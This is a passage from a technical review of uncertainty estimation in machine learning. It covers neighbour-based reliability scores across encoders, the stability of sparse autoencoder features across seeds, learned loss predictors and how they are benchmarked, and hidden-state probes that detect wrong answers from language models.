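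For example, if L = 1, ε = 0.1 and σᵣ = 0.05, the standard deviation of the predictions is at most 0.14 + 0.05 = 0.19. If L = 5, this bound rises to 0.76, which is useless because the standard deviation of a probability cannot exceed 0.5.

The theorem guarantees that the networks agree, but not that they are correct. If every encoder maps a dog close to the same cat, and every head confidently labels that cat as a cat, the bound is tight but all the networks misclassify the dog.

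The score also differs from the theorem in two ways. First, the theorem needs one neighbour that is both close and reliable, but nobody can tell which reference examples are reliable without knowing the tasks. The score therefore counts many shared neighbours to make it more likely that at least one is reliable. Second, the score uses only the order of the distances, so it can be high for an isolated input that has the same nearest neighbours in every encoder but is far from all of them.

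Park and colleagues also argue that an input without consistent neighbours is unreliable, provided that the reference examples are reliable and the heads are bi-Lipschitz, which means that different representations always give different outputs. They say that linear heads meet this condition, but one that turns 512 features into a few scores does not, because changes in most directions do not affect its scores. For such heads, inconsistent neighbours suggest that an input is unreliable but do not prove it.

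### How well neighbours predict reliability

To test the method, Park and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 encoders without labels, using the training methods SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo. For each setting, they trained ten encoders, each with a different seed, and used 5,000 training images as references and 100 neighbours per image. They then trained linear heads to separate every pair of classes (45 tasks for CIFAR-10) and averaged performance on each test image over the nine tasks that involve its class.

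The table shows how well each score ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by reliability, which was measured with the Brier score. The figures are Kendall's τ, the share of image pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. All scores except length use representations scaled to length 1. Shorter distances, longer representations, higher densities and lower variances count as signs of greater reliability.

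| Score | SimCLR, ResNet-18 | BYOL, ResNet-18 | MoCo, ResNet-18 | MoCo, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood consistency | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Distance to nearest reference | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Length | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Density | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Feature variance across encoders | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

With SimCLR, neighbourhood consistency ordered about 66% of image pairs correctly, compared with 63% for nearest distance, 48% for feature variance and the 50% expected from random guessing. Its advantage over distance is small, and with MoCo and a ResNet-50, distance and length both did slightly better than neighbourhood consistency.

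Neighbourhood consistency correlated positively with reliability in every setting, which is its main strength. Nearest distance was much less dependable. When representations were not scaled to length 1, its correlation for SimCLR with the ResNet-18 fell from 0.25 to −0.05, while neighbourhood consistency's fell only from 0.33 to 0.27. Park and colleagues suggest that reliable images tend to have longer representations, which are also farther apart. The correlation for feature variance fell to −0.27, which fits with longer representations having higher variance.

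All the scores were weaker when the researchers trained the encoders on Tiny-ImageNet and tested them on other datasets. The correlations for neighbourhood consistency ranged from 0.01 to 0.16, and representation length did better in 7 of 18 settings. With MoCo and a ResNet-50, for example, length reached 0.18 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.13 for neighbourhood consistency. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) offers a possible reason. In encoders trained with SimCLR and a similar method, images with longer representations were easier to classify from their neighbours, and human labellers agreed more about them. Length also takes much less computation, since it needs only one encoder.

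Feature variance had its best results when ranking the three training methods for each image. With ResNet-18 encoders, it reached correlations of 0.62 to 0.73 on three datasets, compared with 0.31 to 0.46 for neighbourhood consistency. With ResNet-50 encoders, neighbourhood consistency did better, at 0.44 to 0.51 compared with 0.15 to 0.29 for feature variance. Park and colleagues suggest that encoders with the same architecture differ in orientation by similar amounts, so this error cancels out when their scores are compared. Another possible explanation is that there are only three methods to rank. If one of them is better for most images, a score can do well by always putting it first, even if it carries no information about individual images.

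Neighbourhood consistency generally beat the other scores even with only two encoders, and adding more improved it. It worked best with about 100 neighbours, since shorter lists may leave out the reliable references and longer ones include distant examples. Using the score to assess a single encoder still requires training others in the same way for comparison, which is impractical for the largest models. Park and colleagues propose using dropout or small changes to the weights instead, but leave this to future work.

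### What agreement between models means

Two models can look very similar overall and still represent particular inputs differently. Kolling and colleagues list an input's similarities to all the other inputs in each model's representation space, then compute the cosine similarity between the two lists. For two ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, most of the 10,000 test images scored highly, but an average of 710 scored below 0.85. The models' predictions differed most often on images with low scores, and most of those images were misclassified by at least one model.

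Neighbours also seem to be a better basis for comparison than distances. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can get higher similarity scores simply because of their size. After the scores were corrected by comparing them with scores from randomly shuffled data, most of the apparent growth in overall similarity disappeared. Examples still had similar neighbours across models, but the distances between them did not match. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks neighbour overlap among the weaker criteria for matching representations, so shared neighbours do not show that two models represent an input in the same way overall.

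Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, tried to predict the agreement among several models from only one of them, to avoid running the rest. Using CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained with labels, they measured what share of an ImageNet photograph's 50 nearest neighbours in one model were also among its neighbours in the other two. They then trained a small network to predict this share from a single model's representation. The correlation between predicted and measured shares was 0.71 to 0.75, depending on the model. When they used CLIP's representation to predict the agreement among three other models, the correlation was still 0.58, so some images seem to be hard for models in general to place consistently.

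The prediction took about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 21 for the fastest direct measurement, and needed 5 megabytes of storage instead of about 10,000. But it was less accurate on unfamiliar images. The correlation fell to between 0.41 and 0.66 on nine other datasets, and to 0.39 under the heaviest noise.

Disagreement was weakly linked to errors. For linear classifiers on CLIP's features, the average Kendall's τ between disagreement and the Brier score was 0.18 when Ma and colleagues measured the disagreement directly and 0.21 when they used a small network to predict it. They suggest that learning to predict the disagreement removes some of the noise in its measurement. The network may also have learned to recognise difficult images in other ways.

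Predicting agreement from one representation is also vulnerable to feature collapse. If CLIP maps an image of a cat and an image of a dog to the same representation, the prediction is the same for both. Measuring their neighbours in DINOv2 as well might distinguish them.

### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

The same problem arises when researchers try to interpret a language model's representations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each representation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers call these directions features too, and hope each one stands for a recognisable concept. If the directions change with the random seed, it is harder to argue that they are the model's own concepts.

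In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They matched features across each pair and counted a match as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7. The SAEs shared only 30% of their features for Llama 3 8B (131,000 features per SAE) and 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M (about 33,000). Many of the unshared features still had clear interpretations, so a feature can be interpretable without being reproducible.

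In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on one layer of GPT-2. They used TopK SAEs, which keep only the k most active features for each input. With k = 64, about 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Individual unstable features mattered much less than stable ones. Removing unstable features barely affected the reconstruction or the model's next-word predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable features.

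The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered nearly the same part of the space in every SAE. This is similar to the rotation problem. Suppose one SAE learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The highest cosine similarity between the two sets is 0.67, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7, yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data but acknowledge that it may not explain every unstable feature.

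Longer training helped, but about 8% of the features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. An older type of SAE, which penalizes large activations instead of fixing the number of active features, had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the representations less accurately. When SAEs were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but automatic tests still rated many of the features' explanations highly. Checking stability can therefore catch a failure that these tests miss.

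Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They report an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 between matched features of TopK SAEs trained on a language model. They also adapt a theorem showing that, under ideal conditions, the features are unique apart from their order and scale. These conditions include perfect reconstruction, enough varied data and a dictionary in which no two sparse combinations give the same result.

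The average of 0.80 can be consistent with the lower shares of matching features. If 60% of the features matched with a similarity of 0.98 and the rest with 0.53, the average would be 0.80, but 40% would fail a threshold of 0.7. The share of stable features also depends on the settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of features were stable across three seeds with k = 64, but only 3.4% with k = 256.

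Lim and colleagues also used a single SAE to predict which features would be stable, with an AUROC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features with closer neighbours were more stable, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The method worked nearly as well on larger models of the same family. On GPT-2, its AUROC was 0.41, which is below chance, but rescaling the inputs to suit that model raised the AUROC to 0.77.

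Unlike neighbourhood consistency, feature stability describes a direction in the dictionary rather than a particular input. An input could activate only stable features and still be misclassified. To turn stability into an uncertainty score, researchers would need to test whether models make more errors on inputs represented largely by unstable features.

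## Predicting error from the representation, and testing such predictions

Loss prediction needs only one encoder, whereas neighbourhood consistency needs several trained in the same way. It trains a small extra network to predict, from an input's representation, how large the main network's error on that input will be. These predictions work fairly well on new collections of ordinary photographs, but they did worse than chance on satellite images. They also mainly reflect whether an input is ambiguous, not whether it is unfamiliar.

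### Learning to predict the loss

The loss is the number that training tries to lower. For a classifier, it is usually −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct class. If p is 0.7, the loss is 0.36, and if p is 0.05, it is 3.0. A new photograph has no label, so nobody can compute its loss. The extra network, u, estimates it from the representation. In the basic version, training minimises

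L_task + (u(h(x)) − L_task)²

The first term trains the classifier and the second trains u. If u predicts 0.1 for an image with a loss of 0.36, the second term is 0.26² ≈ 0.07.

The second term is lowest when u outputs, for each representation, the average loss of the training inputs that share it. If a cat–dog classifier maps ten training photographs to one point, nine of cats and one of a dog, and gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 there, the loss is 0.105 for each cat and 2.303 for the dog, so u should learn to output 0.325. If the training data contained no dogs, u would learn a very small value at that point and would predict the same small loss for a new dog mapped there, so loss prediction also fails under feature collapse.

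### Keeping the second task out of the encoder

The classifier could reduce the second term by getting worse. For example, if u predicts a loss of 0.5 and the actual loss is 0.36, raising the actual loss would close the gap. Implementations prevent this by treating L_task in the second term as a constant.

Gradients can still pass through u into the encoder, where they change the features to make the loss easier to predict. These changes can conflict with those that help separate the classes. In *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024) found that this conflict made both the classifier and the uncertainty score worse. An earlier version had avoided the worst of this by stopping training early. They instead stopped the gradient between u and the encoder, so that the second term trains only u. On three test datasets, the share of images whose nearest neighbour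 was in the same class rose by 6.5 percentage points. The uncertainty score also improved, but by less than the variation between runs.

Since u no longer affects the encoder, the researchers could compute the representations of the training images once and store them. Training u on a large vision transformer then took about two and a half hours on one processor instead of 18 days. This made it practical to use ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with about 14 million images and 21,800 classes. However, u can use only the information that the encoder already keeps, even when a detail the encoder discards would reveal a likely error.

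The final version also replaces the squared error with a ranking loss. For two images of which the first had the larger task loss, the penalty is

max(0, 0.1 − (u(h(x₁)) − u(h(x₂))))

Predictions of 0.30 and 0.25 give a penalty of 0.05, and a difference of at least 0.1 gives no penalty. The change lets users adapt the network to a task whose losses have a different scale. But the score has no natural unit, so a value of 0.3 does not correspond to a particular error rate.

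### What the classifier already knows

In the example with nine cats and a dog, the best prediction of the loss, 0.325, equals the entropy of the classifier's output. A calibrated classifier already provides an estimate of its loss, so it is not obvious that a second network can improve on it. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) prove that, for problems with two classes, a loss predictor can beat the classifier's own estimate only if the classifier is miscalibrated on some group of inputs that the predictor can identify.

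Suppose the loss is the squared error and the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 for every photograph taken at night, but only 60% of them show cats. The classifier's own estimate of its average loss is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. The true average is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.28. A loss predictor that outputs 0.28 for these photographs reveals a correctable error in the classifier's probabilities. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the average loss to 0.24, and the classifier's own estimate would then match it.

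For a well-trained classifier, a loss predictor that uses the same representation should therefore add little on the same task. Gollakota and colleagues expect more benefit when the loss predictor has extra information, such as a doctor's notes or features from another pretrained model. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the result to selective prediction, where the gap between the model's ranking of inputs and a perfect ranking depends on how well the model can predict its own errors.

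The theorem does not cover new datasets with different classes. The classifier's probabilities refer to the wrong classes there, and a general estimate of image difficulty might transfer better.

### Testing a score against retrieval errors

Because there is no true representation to compare against, Kirchhof considered two ways to test an uncertainty score on new data. One is to compare it with disagreement between human annotators, which is a good reference but requires several labels per image for every new dataset. The other is to check whether uncertainty rises when an image is cropped. This is easy, but a method can specialise in detecting crops, and one method already passed this check 99% of the time.

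In *URL*, Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023) use retrieval errors instead. They find each test image's nearest neighbour in the representation space and count the representation as wrong if the neighbour belongs to a different class. Their metric, R-AUROC, is the AUROC of the uncertainty score for detecting these errors.

The metric needs only ordinary class labels and no trained head. But a neighbour from a different class does not always mean that an image is badly represented. A tabby placed next to a Siamese counts as an error if the classes are breeds but not if they are species. The encoder may also have misplaced the neighbour rather than the image being evaluated.

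The researchers trained eleven methods on the standard ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 and a medium-sized vision transformer. The main score was the average R-AUROC on three datasets with unseen classes: bird species, car models and products from online shops. They used five more datasets, with several human labels per image, to check the metric.

MCInfoNCE, the probabilistic encoder with a proof for ambiguous images, reached the highest average R-AUROC, 0.569, and loss prediction reached 0.568. The output entropy of an ordinary classifier trained on labelled images of the new classes reached 0.68. Such a classifier needed only about two labelled examples per class to match the best transferred scores. A user who can label a few hundred images of birds may therefore gain little from a transferred score. The researchers also chose each method's settings on other classes from the same datasets,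 which gave the transferred scores some advantage.

Good uncertainty estimates on ImageNet did not predict good estimates elsewhere. Most models had an R-AUROC above 0.7 on ImageNet, but the rank correlation between R-AUROC on ImageNet and on new datasets was only 0.09. Ensembles also transferred badly. However, the benchmark's ensembles were ten heads on one shared encoder, so they could not capture disagreement between encoders. The result therefore does not apply to ordinary deep ensembles.

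On the five datasets with human labels, models with a higher R-AUROC also tended to agree better with people about which images were ambiguous (rank correlation 0.80). This is good evidence that the metric can help in choosing between models. But the correlation is across whole models, so it does not show that retrieval errors and human disagreement occur on the same images.

### Pretraining on more images

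With the stopped gradient and ImageNet-21k, Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues raised the average R-AUROC on the three main datasets to about 0.61. They also tested nine other unseen datasets. The R-AUROC was 0.76 on Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects, and 0.74 on photographs of pets, but only 0.50, which is chance, on house numbers. The score worked best on images similar to those in ImageNet-21k.

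The entropy of the ImageNet-21k classifier's output did almost as well as the loss predictor, with an average R-AUROC of 0.648 compared with 0.652 over the twelve datasets, and it did better on five of them. This fits the theorem by Gollakota and colleagues, although these datasets do not satisfy its assumptions. The loss predictor's main practical advantages are that it is much smaller than a head for 21,800 classes and that users can adapt it to other tasks.

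The score is still useful for image search. On the pet photographs, the nearest neighbour was of the wrong breed for 22.8% of queries. When the researchers rejected the most uncertain tenth of queries in each class, the error rate fell to 19.6%, so about half of the rejected queries would have retrieved the wrong breed. When they also removed the most uncertain tenth of database images, the rate fell to 16.3%. This improvement confirms that some retrieval errors come from the neighbour and not the query.

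### Satellite images and image–text models

The method fails under a much larger change of domain. In *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation*, Kondylatos, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained loss predictors on satellite images of Europe and aerial photographs of France, and compared them with the published ones trained on ImageNet. Satellite and aerial images usually show several kinds of land, so the researchers extended the retrieval test. One version measures the share of the neighbour's classes that also appear in the query image. They also replaced AUROC with a generalisation that accepts partial matches and still gives 0.5 at chance.

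The ImageNet predictors scored below chance on nearly every version of the test. Those trained on satellite or aerial images did consistently better than chance, except on one version with very few errors to detect. They also worked in places and settings absent from their training data, including forests in Chile and New Zealand and debris at sea. They worked best when a pixel covered a similar area of ground in training and in use.

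The ImageNet encoder found matching neighbours about as well as the other encoders. Kondylatos and colleagues conclude that the fault lies entirely in the loss predictor. This is plausible, but similar retrieval accuracy does not prove that the encoders keep equally good information about difficulty. Training a new loss predictor on the ImageNet encoder with satellite images would be a more direct test.

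The researchers also removed the images with the highest scores and checked whether a separately trained model had a lower average loss on the rest. It generally did, except on the French aerial photographs, where the scores matched the loss of each image's worst pixel instead of its average loss. The researchers adopted this second measure only after the first had failed, so this result is weaker evidence. It does suggest that a single score can be too little information for an image in which only one corner is hard to interpret.

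Another problem is that difficulty depends on the possible answers. A photograph of an American Eskimo dog is easy to classify if the choices are "dog" and "airplane", but hard if one of them is "Siberian husky". A score computed from the image alone is the same in both cases. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) tests the consequences with CLIP, which compares an image with a written description of each class. The predictor it proposes also uses the representation of the chosen description and a weighted average of the representations of all the candidates.

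Both kinds of predictor were trained on image–caption pairs and applied to twelve new datasets. The false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, which would be 95% for a random score, was 89.1% for prediction from the image alone, 70.5% for CLIP's highest class probability, and 68.6% for the new predictor. The new predictor beat CLIP's highest class probability on only eight of the twelve datasets.

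The advantage was much larger when the predictor was trained on labelled images from the target dataset. On ImageNet, the AUROC for finding errors was 0.787 using the image alone, 0.808 using the highest probability and 0.895 using the new predictor. Adding only the description of the predicted class to the image gave 0.888, so most of the improvement over the image alone came from including the predicted class. Training the predictor to predict whether the answer was wrong worked better than training it to predict the size of the loss.

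### Measuring avoidable error

Retrieval tests do not distinguish errors that a better model could avoid from errors due to ambiguity. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) separate the two with datasets in which many people labelled each image. They treat the share of people who chose each label as its true probability. The model's risk is its expected loss under these probabilities, and its regret is how much this risk exceeds that of the best possible prediction.

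Suppose 60% of annotators call a blurred animal a cat and 40% a dog, while the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9. With the logarithmic loss, the model's risk is 0.98. The best possible prediction, 0.6, has a risk of 0.67, so the regret is the difference, 0.31. For a second image, every annotator says "cat" and the model gives it 0.7. The risk is 0.36, and all of it is regret because the best possible prediction has zero risk. A system designed to avoid errors should reject the first image, since its risk is higher. If the aim is to avoid only the errors due to the model's imperfection, the system should reject the second image, which has the higher regret.

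The researchers ranked fourteen uncertainty methods, including deep ensembles, SNGP and DDU, by how well their epistemic scores identified regret. They then ranked the same methods on three commonly used tests. One was active learning, in which the score is used to choose which new inputs people should label. The table gives the rank correlation between the regret ranking and each of the other three rankings.

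| Other test | CIFAR-10 | Five specialised image datasets (median) | Ages of faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD detection, similar images | 0.18 | – | 0.64 |
| OOD detection, very different images | 0.04 | – | 0.47 |
| OOD detection, images from other specialised datasets | – | 0.21 | – |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Noise cannot explain the low figures for CIFAR-10, since regret rankings from different random seeds had a correlation of 0.93. The ideal score differs between tests. For OOD detection it is the density ratio, which does not depend on the model's errors. For active learning, the best input is the one whose label would most improve the retrained model across all inputs, and labelling an isolated input with high regret may improve it little. On most of the specialised datasets, choosing which inputs to label by their true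 regret was no better than choosing them at random.

Selective prediction agreed with regret mainly because risk and regret ranked the images similarly in most of these datasets. On one set of tree photographs, training on the annotators' full distributions reduced regret to 23% of the risk, and the correlation between the two rankings of methods fell to 0.25.

Regret is also an imperfect reference. Annotators can share a mistake, and regret includes errors from poor training or an unsuitable architecture as well as errors from too little data.

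### Which test supports which claim

Each test supports a different claim about a score.

| Test | The score should be high when | A good result supports the claim that the score detects |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval error | the nearest neighbour has a different class | representations that are badly placed for these classes |
| Human disagreement | annotators give different labels | ambiguous inputs |
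| OOD detection | the input comes from another source | unfamiliar inputs |
| Regret | a better prediction was possible | avoidable errors |

The clearest conflict is between predicting retrieval error and detecting OOD inputs. In the URL benchmark, methods that predict a loss or a variance did well on retrieval error but worse on OOD detection. Class entropy and the length of the representation were among the best scores for OOD detection, but did not transfer well to ranking images within a new dataset. R-AUROC is therefore a poor basis for choosing a score to reject satellite images sent to a pet classifier.

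Regret can also be low when human disagreement is high. If a model gives an ambiguous image exactly the probabilities that the annotators do, its regret on that image is zero.

These conflicts weaken the conclusion by Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues that their pretrained loss predictor's score is aleatoric, with no sign of epistemic uncertainty. The score separated images that people found ambiguous from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.70, but hardly differed between the pretraining data and unseen datasets (AUROC 0.503). The second result does not show that the score is unrelated to regret, because success at OOD detection is only weakly linked to success at finding regret. A loss predictor learns the total risk, which includes both ambiguity and avoidable error.

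Researchers also dispute whether any current method separates the two. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested a wide range of methods on ImageNet and found none whose two scores were separate in practice. Paplhám and colleagues reply that a high correlation between the scores does not prove that a method has failed, because the true quantities were themselves correlated at 0.87 on CIFAR-10. But on two datasets where risk and regret clearly differed, combining a method's two scores was typically only slightly better than using one.

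Regret also depends on a particular head, which is a drawback for someone who wants to reuse the encoder. A high value may mean that the head is bad and the representation is fine. Measuring the regret of the best possible head for each of several tasks would isolate the encoder's share of the error, and would come close to Park and colleagues' definition of reliability. But it would require many human labels per image for each task.

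## What language models' hidden states add to output confidence

A language model can assign high token probabilities to a wrong answer. Its hidden states, the internal representations it computes those probabilities from, contain more information, and a trained probe can sometimes use it to rank correct answers above wrong ones more reliably. In the most direct comparison, adding hidden states raised the AUROC by 0 to 0.036. Other papers report larger gains, but part of those gains probably comes from training the probes on labelled answers, because the output scores they were compared with had no such training.

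### From components to meanings

Most language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network processes each position separately. The layer adds each component's output to the vector, and the running total is the hidden state. After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state, and the output head turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

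Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, sort uncertainty methods by the point in this computation at which they take their measurement. There are four such points, and each determines the next:

component updates → hidden state → token probabilities → distribution over meanings

The updates add up to the hidden state, which the head and softmax turn into token probabilities. Multiplying an answer's token probabilities gives the probability of that answer, and adding the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing gives the probability of that meaning.

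Each step from a language model's internal updates to its output confidence can merge different cases, and no score computed from the result can then separate them, just as no score can separate two images with identical representations. The updates (3, 0) and (−1, 1) add up to the hidden state (2, 1), but so do (1, 1) and (1, 0). The hidden states (2, 1) and (4, 2) give the same token probabilities because rescaling removes the difference in length. If a model gives "10 cents" a probability of 0.5 and "$0.10" a probability of 0.3, their shared meaning has a probability of 0.8, the same as if the two probabilities were 0.7 and 0.1.

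Lost information matters only if the quantity to predict depends on it. The distribution over meanings is not strictly sufficient for predicting whether an answer's meaning is correct, though Liang and colleagues treat it as sufficient. A model could have the same distribution over meanings for two different questions, with a probability of 0.8 for "Paris", and be right about only one of them. Its hidden states could still differ between the two questions.

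### Information that is present but hard to use

A language model's head usually preserves every direction in the last hidden state, unlike the three-class classifier's head, which ignores 510 of 512. This is because the hidden state has only a few thousand features, while the vocabulary often has more than 100,000 tokens. In principle, one could recover the hidden state from the complete token probabilities, except for its length and, in some models, the average of its features.

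Recovering a model's last hidden state from its output probabilities is difficult in practice, because some directions in that state affect the token scores so weakly that the probabilities would have to be very precise. Common confidence measures also reduce the whole distribution to one number, such as its highest probability or its entropy. The hidden states of earlier layers may also contain information that is absent from the last one.

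Liang and colleagues distinguish between the information present at a given point in the network and the information that a particular method can use. The information present can only shrink on the way to the output, but the usable information can also grow. For example, a simple probe may fail to detect from a hidden state that the model would give five different answers in five attempts, whereas sampling five answers makes this obvious.

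### A test with nested probes

To measure how much usable information each point contains, Liang and colleagues trained probes to predict whether an answer was correct. They used Qwen2.5-7B with and without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions), and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. The models answered short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. For each question, the researchers generated one answer by always choosing the most likely token, and sampled 20 more to estimate the distribution over meanings.

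The first probe used only features of the sampled meanings. The researchers then added features of the token probabilities, then of the hidden states, and finally of the component updates. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct answers from wrong ones.

| Features available to the probe | TriviaQA, Qwen (tuned) | TriviaQA, Qwen (base) | TriviaQA, Llama (tuned) | PopQA, Qwen (tuned) | MMLU, Qwen (tuned) |
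|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled meanings | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.882 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| + token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| + hidden states | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.899 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| + component updates | 0.910 | 0.901 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

For the instruction-tuned Qwen model, adding hidden states to output confidence reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 11.6% to 9.2% on TriviaQA and from 7.1% to 3.5% on PopQA. The other two models improved by at most 0.8 percentage points on either dataset. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning may change how information about correctness is spread across the hidden state, but the Llama model is also instruction-tuned and improved by only 0.5 percentage points on TriviaQA.

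Adding hidden states changed the AUROC on MMLU by between −0.003 and 0.004. MMLU answers are single letters, so their wording varies little, and the token probabilities already cover nearly everything the model might answer.

The rising order in the table is weak evidence for the theory, because each probe also had all the features of the previous one, and a well-fitted probe should rarely get worse with more features. The size of each gain is more informative, but it depends on the order in which the researchers added the features. If sampled meanings and hidden states contain the same information, the gain from that information is attributed to the sampled meanings, which were added earlier. The 0.908 is the result for all three kinds of features together, and hidden states alone may do better or worse than the small gains suggest.

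On open-ended questions, hidden states helped most where the model was wrong with high confidence. Users cannot find these errors by looking for low token probabilities. Liang and colleagues kept only the questions on which the tuned Qwen model's confidence exceeded a threshold, then gradually raised the threshold. Every probe did worse on the remaining questions, but the differences between the probes grew on the open-ended ones.

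The researchers also split the last hidden state into a part that strongly affects the token scores and a remainder that affects them weakly. A probe on the remainder alone predicted correctness well, but a probe on the full hidden state was barely better than one on the first part. This suggests that the advantage of hidden states does not come from directions that barely affect the token scores. The features the researchers computed from the token probabilities may summarise the first part too coarsely.

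### The spread of hidden states over several answers

Some scores based on hidden states don't require correctness labels. INSIDE, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, samples several answers to the same question and records a middle-layer hidden state for each. It then computes the covariance matrix of these states and summarises its eigenvalues, the variances along the matrix's main directions. If the answers agree, their hidden states should be close together and the eigenvalues small.

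The summary is a form of entropy, so it depends on the logarithms of the eigenvalues. Suppose the hidden states vary in only two directions. If the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, the average logarithm is 0.69. If the answers are almost identical and the eigenvalues are 0.04 and 0.01, the average is −3.91.

INSIDE can treat "10 cents" and "$0.10" as the same answer without a separate model to compare their meanings, provided that their hidden states are similar. But it measures only disagreement between answers. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a low uncertainty score, even if a probe could detect from its hidden state that the answer is probably wrong. INSIDE also needs the answers to vary. On MMLU, where the sampled answers had almost identical hidden states, Liang and colleagues found that the method did no better than chance.

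*ACTMAP* (Dardini and Calegari, 2026) compared INSIDE with mean token entropy, the entropy of the token probabilities averaged over the answer. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-8B, INSIDE had an AUROC of 0.742 and mean token entropy had 0.847. Across three models and four tasks, INSIDE averaged 0.67 and mean token entropy 0.74, and INSIDE did better in only three of the twelve combinations. INSIDE also needed ten extra answers per question, whereas mean token entropy was computed from the original answer.

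### Distance to another token

A language model chooses each token as a classifier would, with one class for every token in the vocabulary. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) use this similarity to adapt two scores, designed to detect out-of-distribution images, to detect hallucinations. They count every incorrect answer as a hallucination.

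Let z be the vector that the head receives, w₁ the head's weights for the highest-scoring token, and μ an estimate of the average z in training. The first score measures how closely z points in the direction of that token's weights:

w₁ᵀ(z − μ) / ‖z − μ‖

The second measures how far z would have to move before another token c had the highest score. If the scores of the two tokens are s₁ and s_c, this is

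(s₁ − s_c) / (‖w₁ − w_c‖ · ‖z − μ‖)

averaged over the k most likely alternatives. For both measures, the researchers average the values over all the tokens in an answer, and a low average suggests a hallucination.

Usually only a model's developer can compute μ from the training data. Liu and colleagues instead use the point where scores vary least across all tokens, which is the origin if the head has no added constants. On CSQA, a set of commonsense questions, this worked better than an average taken from the dataset's own training questions (AUROC 0.661 vs. 0.628).

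For example, suppose z is (2, 1), the head has no added constants, and the vocabulary has two tokens with weights (2, 0) and (0, 1). The scores are 4 and 1, so the first token has a probability of 0.95. The length of z is 2.24, so the first measure is 4/2.24 = 1.79. The difference between the weights also has a length of 2.24, so the second measure is 3/(2.24 × 2.24) = 0.60.

Both measures can be computed from the token scores, the head's weights and the length of z, so they mostly reuse information that reaches the output. They may be more useful than probabilities because they do not level off. Increasing the difference between two token scores from 6 to 12 raises the top probability only from 0.998 to 0.99999, but doubles the distance to the other token if z keeps the same length.

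On three sets of reasoning questions, the second measure had an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.76 with Llama-3.2-3B and between 0.72 and 0.78 with Qwen2.5-7B. Its AUROC was 0.01 to 0.05 higher than the best competing score in each case. The researchers used some labelled questions to choose k, but a version that averages over the whole vocabulary needs no labels and did nearly as well. Computing either measure added less than 3% to the time per token.

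Three of the competing methods compare several answers, but each had only three samples and might have done better with more. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long. On TruthfulQA, which uses open-ended questions to test common misconceptions, the first measure reached 0.68, compared with 0.64 for perplexity, a standard score based on the average log probability of the tokens.

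### Using all layers and tokens

A language model computes a hidden state for every layer and token, but most probes read only one. Dardini and Calegari's ActMap summarises all of them. It first averages neighbouring features until 128 remain. For each layer and feature, it then computes 12 statistics over the answer's tokens, such as the average in each quarter, the final value and the overall trend. Finally, it averages neighbouring layers to reduce the layers of any model to 32, so every answer becomes a table of 12 × 32 × 128 = 49,152 numbers. A classifier trained on labelled answers uses this table to estimate the probability that the answer is correct.

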